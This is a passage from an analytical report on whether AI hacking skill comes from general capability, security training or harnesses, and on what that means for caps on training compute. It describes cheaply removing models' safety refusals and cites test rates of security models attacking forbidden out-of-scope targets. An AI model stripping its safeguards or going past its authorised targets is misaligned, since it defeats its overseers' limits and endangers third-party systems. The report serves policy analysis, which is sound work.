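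A more basic reply from people who think practice matters most is that OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, including many software engineering tasks, before the experiment began. Wallace and colleagues give this as their reason for not expecting dramatic changes. On this reading, the experiment measured the small gain to be expected from 264 more exercises after very many similar ones, not how much the earlier practice had contributed to the model.

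This reply would explain the contrast with CTF-Dojo, in which 486 verified records raised a Qwen3 model's average by about ten points. Qwen3 had probably had less training as an agent, so it still had basic habits to learn from the records, such as checking a result before moving on. If so, the same few hundred examples would help a poorly trained base model a lot but add almost nothing to a well-trained one.

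The reply doesn't fully explain the results of Yang and colleagues, who doubled the CyberGym score of Qwen 3.5, a much newer and larger model that came out after agent training had become common. Yang's team trained on real flaws in real programs, which OpenAI's data lacked, and its test closely resembled its training. OpenAI trained on easier puzzles and tested on harder ones. Both results can be right if security training teaches a model to do a particular kind of task well but helps little with harder tasks or long attacks.

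The reply also changes what the two camps disagree about. If gpt-oss got its general ability partly from practice environments, then general capability is not an alternative to practice, and the question is whether the practice has to involve security. The faults that Wallace and colleagues recorded suggest that it often doesn't, since ordinary programming tasks could teach a model to manage its time or persist with a promising approach.

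### The origin of Claude Mythos Preview's abilities

In April 2026, a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave strong support to the view that hacking skill follows general capability. Anthropic reported that the model had found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old, the oldest being a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview also wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws, and people without security expertise could use the model to find and exploit sophisticated flaws.

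Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities. It said they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If that is correct, one of the biggest advances in automated hacking was a by-product of general improvements, and any developer that reaches the same level of general capability should expect similar abilities, whether or not it wants them.

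The words "not explicitly trained" don't rule out security exercises among the many tasks in a large reinforcement learning program. Xiaomi's general model, MiMo-V2.6, was trained on such exercises. Keeping hacking out of a coding model's training altogether would also be hard, since finding the input that breaks a program is a normal part of testing software. Anthropic doesn't publish a list of its training tasks, so outsiders can't check how much security practice the model had.

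A developer could settle the question by training two copies of a leading model, one of them without any security tasks, and comparing their hacking skill. No developer has published such an experiment at this scale, and the cost of training the second copy makes one unlikely. Without that comparison, Anthropic's statement is good evidence that a model can gain hacking skill without its developer aiming for it, but weak evidence that security data contributes nothing.

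### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's 2026 releases allow a different comparison, between what an improvement in general ability did for hacking and what specialization added to a model of the same generation. The company's main general model in July was GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had further training for security work. In September it released a new general model, GPT-6 Astra, and in November GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security researchers.

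The general improvement from Sol to Astra was large. The best outside measurements come from Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of the same name that uses real mobile devices, databases and networks with their normal defenses on. Nobody plants flaws in them, and the model gets no hint about where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol. On CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, the score rose from 27% to 59%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra also completed the British government's hardest cyber range in every finished run, while Sol never did.

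Astra improved at many things at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists leading results in computer use, software engineering, science and mathematics as well as security, and credits them to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. We would expect this pattern if all of these scores depend on a common set of abilities. But training on many kinds of task can also raise many scores together, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of Astra's reinforcement learning involved security.

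Specialization gave smaller and less consistent gains. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse at discovering flaws and writing reports. The extra training improved exploit development but apparently weakened the other two skills.

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings for its models also support this view. A model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the general-purpose Astra as the company's first model to reach this level. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a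 less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber reached only the level below, High. Astra belongs to the next generation of models and came out less than a month after GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The comparison between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra is the cleanest, because one is a version of the other. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber does better on most security tasks. But Irregular's testing found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's set of challenges.

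The exception fits neither view well. The general view expects general ability to matter most on long tasks, yet those are the tasks where security training helped. Possibly Astra was already so good at individual steps that there was little left to improve, but OpenAI could still teach it how to organize a long security project. If so, specialized training on top of a very strong model may be more valuable than one would infer from the average scores, because real intrusions are long.

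OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Cyber don't separate the effect of security training from that of general capability. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers, which is more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were new. But GPT-6 Cyber differs from Sol in its base model as well as its security training, so the increase could come mostly from the base model, Astra.

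Much of OpenAI's specialization also changes a model's willingness to help, not its skill. General models refuse many security requests because attackers make the same ones. Axios reported that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, while Sol answered 1.5%. A customer would find the specialized model far more useful even if both had the same knowledge. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber not to attack systems outside its assignment. Riley reports that in a test with tempting but forbidden targets, it went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

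An attacker with an open-weight model would see the same effect, because removing the model's refusals can make it much more dangerous with little compute and without teaching it anything. Wallace and colleagues used a short extra round of reinforcement learning to reduce gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its general ability intact. Studies that compare a retrained model with an original that refuses can therefore mistake ability the original already had for a gain from security training.

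### Model size and dangerous capability

If hacking skill follows general capability, it should also rise with the size of general models without special training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers removed the models' safeguards and measured their abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking. The dangerous capability of the models without safeguards grew substantially with size, and so did the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

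A model's size is only a rough guide to its training compute, as OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models show, but within one family the two are closely related. Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the smallest took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, the middle one 6 × 10^24 and the largest 4 × 10^25. The 10^24 FLOP cap that Miotti and Wasil proposed would have allowed only the smallest.

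These tests mostly measure knowledge, which is easier to test than the ability to carry out an attack. A model may correctly answer a question about a type of flaw but still fail to find that flaw in a large program. The relation between size and skill is also strongest among models of the same age, since the compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year.

### What a cap would do if this view is right

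If hacking skill follows general capability, a cap on training compute would be much more effective than if practice material matters most. A state that could not train a large general model would have no low-compute way to match its hacking skill, since security training would only adjust what the base model can already do. Inspectors could concentrate on large training runs and worry less about small groups with a few rented chips.

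How well the cap would work depends on its level. A cap that permits a model like Astra also permits its hacking skill, even if no developer trains a specialized version. OpenAI does not publish the training compute of its leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra would have been legal under the 10^27 FLOP limits that Aguirre and others propose.

General capability can also improve without a larger pretraining run. OpenAI's CTF score nearly tripled between August and November 2025, a short time to pretrain a new model. Much of the gain probably came from post-training, and OpenAI had the data and chips to do far more of it than an outside group could. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would limit such gains in existing models because it restricts post-training separately. A rule that counts only pretraining, which Heim and Koessler prefer for regulatory thresholds, would not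 limit them.

The view is least reassuring about open-weight models that developers have already published, because no treaty can recall them. If hacking skill comes mainly from general capability, anyone who downloads a strong general model has most of what they need and can cheaply remove its refusals. The date a compute cap takes effect may therefore matter as much as its FLOP limit.

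## The view that the software and expertise around the model matter most

Many people who build security tools think the model is the easiest part of a system to replace. They attribute most of the system's hacking skill to the harness and the experts who decide what goes into it. On this view, a team with an ordinary model and a good harness can match a team with a much stronger model, at least at some tasks.

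The view became prominent in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. Fort (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, wrote that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", a moat being an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Stanislav Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, a security company that sells a system for finding and repairing flaws, so it profits if customers believe the claim. Provos (2026), in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, calls finding flaws "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advises firms to build harnesses that work with any model, because "the harness is the bit that lasts".

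Fort notes that finding a flaw involves choosing which of thousands of functions to read, spotting what is wrong with them and discarding false alarms. Fort argues that a cheap model can do much of the reading if the harness gives it the right code and checks its answers. A cheap model can also read everything, while users of an expensive one have to be selective.

### Small models shown the right code

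Fort isolated the code containing two flaws that Mythos Preview had found. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, that let an outsider take full control of a file server. He gave the FreeBSD function to eight small, cheap or open-weight models with a short explanation of its role, and asked each for a security assessment. The models had no tools and answered in a single step. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20B, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token.

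The models differed sharply on the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Recognizing it requires combining several oddities in the code that each look harmless alone. Only gpt-oss-120B explained the whole flaw. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as sound.

After Fort published these results, a reader gave gpt-oss-20B the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran most of the models three times on the old and the repaired versions. The models found the flaw in the old code every time, but most of them also reported a flaw in the repaired code.

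| Model | Runs that correctly called the repaired FreeBSD code safe | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not tested | C+ |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |

This weakens the result for the FreeBSD flaw considerably, since a model that called all code unsafe would also have found it every time. Fort accepts that his prompt probably pushed the models toward reporting a flaw, and he sees the false alarms as the reason a harness is necessary. He also accepts that Mythos Preview stands out at inventing new ways to exploit a flaw. In his tests, he asked the models only to reason about exploits, not to build them.

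### Scanning a whole operating system

A week later, Fort's *System Over Model* (2026) described nano-analyzer, a scanner that doesn't rely on hand-picked code. It is a single program of about 1,700 lines. For each file, a cheap model summarizes where outside data enters and then looks for flaws. Finally, it reviews each finding several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence. The model never runs any code or decides where to look next.

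Fort tested the scanner on the FreeBSD flaw with the full file of 1,653 lines instead of the single function. In three runs each, gpt-oss-120B found the flaw three times, gpt-oss-20B twice and Qwen3 32B once. All three had found it every time in the isolated function, so the isolation had helped the two weaker models. When Fort asked gpt-oss-20B directly about the repaired function, it falsely reported a flaw in every run, but inside the scanner it correctly reported none in every run. The model was the same, so the scanner must have made the difference, though three runs is a very small sample.

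Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range at the time. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of candidates. Fort's team, helped by stronger coding assistants, examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest. Several were real, including a memory flaw about 26 years old, although FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was. The model fees for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests came to under $100, excluding the reviewers' time. Fort says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

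In June 2026 the researcher clearbluejar, who sells a course on such methods, repeated the exercise independently in *System Over Model, Tested*. The test ran AISLE's scanner with gpt-oss-20B and Gemma 4 31B on the roughly 50 files of FreeBSD code around the known flaw. Each model can run on one consumer graphics card.

Both models missed the flaw at first. Gemma described a safety check that the code didn't contain, and gpt-oss-20B reached conflicting conclusions in its three reviews of the flaw. When clearbluejar repeated the relevant steps, Gemma found the flaw all 17 times, and gpt-oss-20B accepted it 11 times out of 14. A single run can therefore make a model look much weaker than it is, which is a reason to be cautious about every small test in this dispute.

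False alarms were a more lasting problem. Only one of the 30 findings accepted in Gemma's first run was a real defect, and it was not the flaw in question. clearbluejar then added a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and gpt-oss-20B's 21 to 4, and in separate checks the stage kept the real flaw five times out of five. All of this cost about $12. The results are good evidence that software can make a weak model's output usable. However, clearbluejar built the new stage knowing which flaw it had to keep, and someone still had to check the remaining findings by hand.

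### Ordinary models in expert-built harnesses

Provos used stronger models than Fort did, though none was restricted like Mythos Preview. In his harness, IronCurtain, one copy of the model coordinates the others. It keeps a written journal and decides which specialized copy should work next, but never reads the target's code. Each copy can start afresh and catch up from the journal, so a long investigation doesn't overload the model's memory. Provos also trusts a finding only after seeing a program that triggers the suspected flaw.

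His first test used the OpenBSD flaw, which he knew well because he had added the faulty code himself in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced Anthropic model, identified the flaw but didn't demonstrate it. Provos then steered the stronger Opus 4.6 by hand until it demonstrated the flaw. He had chosen the code that the models examined, so the test is weak evidence of whether they could have found the flaw in a whole operating system.

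His later runs are better evidence. After he improved the harness, it found previously unreported flaws and bugs in four widely used open-source projects. For one of them, he used the same harness but replaced Anthropic's models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. This setup found an 18-year-old flaw. GLM 5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for the Anthropic models, and cost $30, roughly as much as Sonnet.

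Provos still thinks the model matters, despite his title. A smaller distilled version of Qwen 3.5 could not run his harness, and he switched to Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the 18-year-old flaw was. He concludes that a harness needs a model of a certain minimum quality, and that open-weight models are now good enough.

Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, reports a similar pattern on compiled programs, which are harder to analyze than source code because they contain only machine instructions. The open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5 found the flaw in neither program in the original setup, but both found it in both programs with an improved harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, did not improve.

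Iozzo warns that his experiment covers one bug and ten runs, and that the harness contained hints. Those hints may be useless for other bugs, so the improvement could be much smaller on programs he had not studied. DeepSeek V4 Pro's result shows that a harness can suit one model and not another. Iozzo attributes differences between the open-weight models to post-training as well as the harness.

### Whether isolating the code does the hard part

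The main criticism of AISLE's first test is that Fort had already done the hard part by choosing which function to show the models. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) calls this "pulling the needle out of the haystack". Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested five models on the same two flaws, with eight attempts each. The five included Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then the leading public models of the three large American developers.

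No model fully identified either flaw when Semgrep gave it the whole file. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight attempts, but each time it reported something else first. GPT-5.4 named it in two. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, all three American models recognized the problem in all eight attempts. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, even with only the faulty function supplied. Gemini missed it every time, and Opus 4.6 fully explained it once.

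Fort anticipated the objection in his first article, where he wrote that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic scan. He argues that a well-designed harness routinely isolates code, because it divides a program into pieces and asks the model about each one. He points out that Anthropic's harness had Claude rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then started copies of the model on the highest-ranked files.

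Semgrep's results partly support this reply, since models that had failed succeeded when given the code in smaller pieces. A harness can split every file this way without knowing where the flaw is, but it then has to handle false alarms from the other pieces. AISLE's scanner found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone pointing it to the function, which answers the criticism for that flaw. Fort reports no such test for the OpenBSD flaw, which had best separated strong models from weak ones.

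antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, thinks no harness can close that gap by giving a weak model more attempts. Repeated runs of a model eventually cover all the ideas it is capable of having, he argues, and from then on only a more intelligent model would help. He tried weak models on the OpenBSD flaw and found that they listed suspicious features of the code without understanding why the combination was dangerous. Wallace and colleagues' curve for gpt-oss implies that any model with some chance of success will get there after enough attempts. antirez's claim is that for some flaws the chance is effectively zero.

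He gives no counts, and gpt-oss-120B did explain the OpenBSD flaw in Fort's test, though Fort's question included a hint about the kind of error to look for. In one of Semgrep's runs, which matches antirez's description well, DeepSeek R1 mentioned every component of the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* (June 2026) draws on a different kind of evidence, the public record of who reported which flaws. He counts three catalogued FreeBSD vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and three to AISLE, which searched the code after Anthropic had. AISLE has five credits for the April release of OpenSSL, and Anthropic has one, for a flaw that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. He claims that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws but not at writing exploits.

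Outside maintainers confirmed that these flaws are real, which makes them more convincing evidence than a test on known flaws. But nobody outside the two companies knows how much effort each put into each project, and Anthropic may have findings it has not yet disclosed. AISLE's commercial system also uses a range of models, at times including Anthropic's, and Fort describes the open-source-derived ones as "fine-tuned and scaffolded". The record is good evidence that AISLE's whole system competes with Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but it doesn't show how much the harness, the models and any security training they received each contributed.

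### Which models gain most from a harness

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) measured the effect of a harness on models of different strength. Four models searched for flaws in an open-source program in real use. The flaws were not yet public, so the models were less likely to have memorized them, though they may have seen the code in training. The models worked first from a minimal prompt, then from an expert-written prompt and a map of how the program's functions call one another and where data flows. The researchers scored each model by the flaws it found, giving more weight to serious ones.

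The improved harness raised the score by 86% for Gemma 4 31B, 36% for GLM 5.1 and 20% for Composer 2.5, a cheap but strong model. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model earlier in 2026, gained only 2%, which is within the variation between runs. A strong model can apparently find most of what the harness supplies without help. If this holds for other programs, a good harness narrows the gap between weak and strong models, but it will matter less as general models improve. The study covers only one program, and it changed the prompt and the map together, so it can't show which helped.

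A harness can also combine models. In a larger comparison of 24 configurations, Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct flaws. No configuration found more than 60.4% of them, and one in seven was found by only one model. Hacktron, another security vendor, describes a similar test in *open weight models vs frontier models*. It ran eight models one at a time in its own harness, and the open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones, but not by much.

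De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, took the idea furthest by having their 4-billion-parameter model only score each function, without writing any text. The model is a poor detector on its own. At a standard cutoff, it catches 15% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 6% of safe ones. If one function in 200 is flawed, that means about 80 false alarms for every flaw it catches.

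De Wachter and colleagues therefore use the scores only to decide what to read first. Conventional software picks the candidates without a model, for example by finding places where programmers fixed one copy of a mistake but not another. The team tested the ranking on 75 past flaws from projects where they had found nothing. The model put the faulty function among the project's top 25 candidates in 21% of cases, 1.4 times as often as chance.

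De Wachter and colleagues used three desktop machines, listed at $6,950 each by October 2026, to search more than 4,000 open-source projects, and confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws. But the small model's contribution seems modest. Stronger coding agents and people did all the checking, and the team doesn't report what that cost. They think the harness's design matters more than the model's size, but say they did not run a controlled comparison of model sizes. Their project is good evidence that searching for flaws can be very cheap, and weaker evidence that a team could manage without a strong model altogether.

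### What a harness needs instead of training compute

A harness is ordinary software and written instructions, so building one takes almost no training compute. AISLE's scanner is one file, and Cloudflare's system began as about 450 lines of instructions. No proposed cap would limit writing such software.

Running a harness takes little compute compared with the caps. An investigation that used 27 million tokens, like Provos's runs with GLM 5.1, would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP if the model used 100 billion parameters for each token and two operations per parameter. That is roughly a two-thousandth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty would start to require approval, and running a harness isn't training.

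A cap could still affect this route by limiting which models people can put in the harness. The models in AISLE's tests are small to run, but the strictest caps would forbid training another model like gpt-oss-120B, the best of them. People could still put the published gpt-oss-120B in better harnesses. If open-weight models already clear Provos's floor for finding flaws, a cap comes too late to prevent that. It might do more to slow exploit writing, where even Fort thinks the strongest models have a real advantage.

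A harness does need human expertise. Provos knew the OpenBSD code from working on it, and the people behind most of these tests work in security. According to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, people at AISLE choose the targets, oversee the system and improve it, but don't search for the flaws themselves. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) write that users of an open-weight model save the fees for a closed one but take on the costs of computing, engineering and checking results. They argue for comparing the total cost of whole systems that reach the same quality.

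Models are starting to supply some of this expertise. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a model that set up automated crash testing for zlib, a widely used compression library, work that used to require a specialist. The company credits the result to automation, strict rules about what counted as a real finding, and a model able to apply those rules. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. If strong models can build their own harnesses, harness quality will depend increasingly on general capability, and a cap on training would matter more than people who hold this view expect.

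Expertise is also easy to copy once someone has written it into software. AISLE, Provos and clearbluejar have all published their code, so a team without their experience can start from what they built.

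## How much of a specialized model's skill comes from its base model and its teacher

The three views disagree first about where a specialized model's skill comes from. People who stress practice material point out how little compute the security training takes. People who stress general capability reply that this training works only because someone had already used far more compute to train the base model, and often a teacher model too. Published figures allow rough estimates of the compute used for each, but it is harder to determine how much each contributed to the skill.

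### The compute in the security training

An outsider can estimate a run's training compute from its hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. At full utilization, the budget that Wei and colleagues set themselves, eight hours on one chip, comes to

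1 × 28,800 × 10^15 × 1 ≈ 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

Outflank trained its malware-writing model, Dante-7B, for 69 hours on eight H100s, which comes to

8 × 248,400 × 10^15 × 1 ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

The same sum for the reinforcement learning behind PrivEsc-LLM, the 4-billion-parameter model from TU Wien, gives about 1.7 × 10^20.

These figures are upper limits, because no run keeps its chips fully busy. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization when they estimate the compute of large runs, and utilization in small projects is often much lower. Dante's fine-tuning stage went through about 53,000 examples twice. If an average example was 10,000 tokens long, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about an eighth of what the eight chips could have done in the 13 hours. Utilization can be even lower in reinforcement learning, because chips may sit idle while the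 practice environment checks an attempt. In each pass through Outflank's 455 tasks, the model wrote 3,185 programs, and a full test of one program could take several minutes.

Dante's scores were still rising when Outflank ended the run to save money, so its total also isn't the point where more training stops helping.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred records takes even less compute. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 486 records in two passes. Even if every record was 40,000 tokens long, the rule of thumb gives less than 10^19 FLOP. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), an earlier project, got a similar score from 9,464 unchecked records. It also made two passes, so on the same assumption it needed about twenty times as much compute, most of which CTF-Dojo saved by checking its data.

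The security run by Yang and colleagues may have used the most compute of any published. They retrained all 397 billion parameters of Qwen 3.5 on 256 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s and ran at full speed, they would pass 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty's monitoring level, in about eleven hours. An estimate based on tokens is lower. The model uses 17 billion parameters for each token, and the team made three passes through the data, so reaching 10^22 FLOP would have taken about 250,000 records of the maximum permitted length. ARVO, a public collection that was one of their main sources of flaws, contains only about 6,100 flaws, so the true figure is probably below 10^22. An inspector who counted chip time could therefore reach a much higher total than one who counted tokens for the same run.

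### The compute in the base model and the teacher

The rule of thumb also gives the compute of the base models. Alibaba has reported using up to 18 trillion tokens to pretrain Qwen2.5, another 5.5 trillion for the programming version that Outflank started from, and 36 trillion for Qwen3. For Dante's base model, the sum is

6 × (7 × 10^9 parameters) × (23.5 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 10^24 FLOP,

or about 500 times the compute of the security training.

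Most of these projects also used a teacher model. Outflank took about 6,000 of Dante's fine-tuning examples from DeepSeek R1. Yang and colleagues produced their records with GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The technical report for GLM 5.2's predecessor, *GLM-5* (2026), gives 28.5 trillion training tokens and 40 billion active parameters, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The table assumes the same compute for GLM 5.2, and assumes that Qwen 3.5 was trained on as many tokens as Qwen3.

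| Project | Security training (FLOP) | Pretraining of the base model (FLOP) | Training of the teacher (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' eight-hour budget | 3 × 10^19 | Qwen2.5 32B: 3.5 × 10^24 | No teacher |
| CTF-Dojo, largest model | Under 10^19 | Qwen3 32B: 7 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3: 3 × 10^24 |
| Dante-7B | 2 × 10^21 | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: 1 × 10^24 | DeepSeek R1: 4 × 10^24 |
| CyberFactory | Probably under 10^22 | Qwen 3.5: 4 × 10^24 | GLM 5.2: 7 × 10^24 |

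Every base model and teacher in the table took about 10^24 FLOP or more to train, which is the strictest cap proposed, although several count as small. The most extreme case is gpt-oss-120B, which uses only about 5 billion parameters per token.

By the rule of thumb, a model that size would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Qwen3, to use the 5 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues cite for it. If their FLOP estimate is right, OpenAI probably spent much of the compute on something other than ordinary pretraining, most likely reinforcement learning.

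Security training with 2 × 10^21 FLOP can double a base model's score, but nobody could train a useful hacking model from scratch with that much compute. The contributions of the base model and the security training depend on each other, so they don't add up to 100%, and each one's share of the compute doesn't measure its share of the skill.

A better base model starts out stronger and also learns more from the same security data, at least within the model families tested. The CTF-Dojo records helped the 32-billion-parameter model almost twice as much as they helped the two smaller ones, and Lbath and colleagues also saw much larger gains with their largest base model than with their smallest.

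Some of what looks like general capability in a modern base model is practice at finding and repairing software faults, which is close to finding exploitable flaws. Between pretraining and post-training, Z.ai trained GLM-5 on about 1.5 trillion tokens, with extra weight on long documents and synthetic records of models doing tasks. The company also collected about 10 million pairs of software problem reports and the code changes that answered them, totaling about 160 billion tokens. One training pass over those pairs would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly twenty times the compute used for all of Dante's security training.

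### What a teacher passes on

Using a teacher takes very little compute. If each of the 6,000 examples DeepSeek R1 wrote for Dante took 10,000 tokens, producing them all took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or a millionth of the compute DeepSeek used to train R1. Any number of developers can use the same teacher this way.

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a student learns. Their teacher, GLM 5.2, worked from a written guide on how to explore a program systematically and check its evidence. It explored this way in nearly all of its attempts with the guide, and in fewer than 4% without it. The student, Qwen 3.5, never saw the guide. Before training, it used this kind of exploration about once in a hundred attempts, but after fine-tuning on the teacher's successful records, it did so an average of 1.32 times per attempt. The share of attempts in which it submitted five or more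 answers to a task also fell from 10.4% to 2.0%.

Part of the student's skill came from human experts, through the teacher. The guide was part of the harness, and fine-tuning built it into the model's parameters. This partly supports the view that software and expertise matter most, but it also means that a small amount of training can make that expertise permanent and easy to copy.

The student's win over its teacher, GLM 5.2, is less impressive than it first looks. GLM 5.2 scored 43.3% on CyberGym when Yang and colleagues allowed an hour per task, but Z.ai lists it at 77.2% on the download page for GLM-5.3, a later model. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on CyberGym in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with no time limit.

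The student might also have done better with more time, but nobody has tested it with longer attempts. One explanation is that the training mainly taught the student to work faster. The guide's effect on GLM 5.2 also suggests this, since that model scored 46.5% with the guide in attempts of only 15 minutes. Speed matters in an attack, but solving the same tasks sooner is a smaller advance than solving tasks the teacher never could.

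In a more direct kind of distillation, the student makes its own attempts and the training compares the two models token by token. For each token the student wrote, the training signal is

log (probability the teacher gave the token ÷ probability the student gave it),

which is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student did. Z.ai used this method as the last stage of GLM-5's training, with earlier versions of the same model as teachers, to restore skills that later training had weakened. A developer could use it in the same way to combine several specialized models into one, which would help with the problem that each of them does a single task. It requires the teacher's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them, but companies that sell access to closed models usually withhold most of them.

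A teacher can also help select training problems without supplying any examples. When Z.ai chose mathematics and science problems for GLM-5, it kept those that its previous model almost always failed but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Aguirre proposes adding a teacher's compute to the student's total, but that rule might not cover this case, because the student doesn't train on the stronger models' answers.

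The chain of teachers may also be longer than it looks. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may itself be the result of illegal distillation. This is unconfirmed, but if they are right, the model that Yang and colleagues trained depends on at least one more large training run. Outsiders would struggle to prove such a link. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and Britain have relied on developers to report their own compute, and have no independent way to check whether a developer got around a threshold by distillation or fine-tuning.

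### The same base model with more post-training

Z.ai's 2026 releases come closest to a natural experiment on how much the base model matters, because several of them share a base. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the consultancy noze, reports that on CyberGym's public ranking as of August 18, GLM-4.7 scored 23.5%, GLM-5 scored 43.2% and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7%. Z.ai submitted all three and used the same harness, Claude Code.

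Between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, the company introduced a new base model with about twice as many parameters as the GLM-4.5 generation and improved the post-training. The score rose by about 20 points. Between GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, it changed only the post-training, and the score rose by more than 25 points. On this benchmark, further post-training of an existing base model raised the score at least as much as a new generation of base model did.

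Some of that gain might come from the test conditions. Z.ai limited GLM-5 to 250 minutes per task and ran the test once, according to a copy of its notes on FriendliAI's *GLM 5* page. If GLM-5.1 had more generous settings, they would account for part of the difference. The harness can also change a score by this much. Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1 in its own security harness, in which one copy of the model manages others, and scored 84.0%, about 15 points above Z.ai's result with the same model. The 84.0% is a corrected figure, because Tencent's first test had given the model feedback from the repaired program.

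The larger uncertainty is whether the new post-training included security tasks. Z.ai lists three kinds of environment for GLM-5's long-task reinforcement learning: software engineering (more than 10,000 environments), terminal work, and web search. None is about security. If GLM-5.1 was trained only on more of the same, the gain is strong evidence that ordinary programming practice produces hacking skill. If Z.ai added security environments, the gain is evidence that security practice matters. NVIDIA, which also offers GLM-5.1, lists the model's training data as undisclosed.

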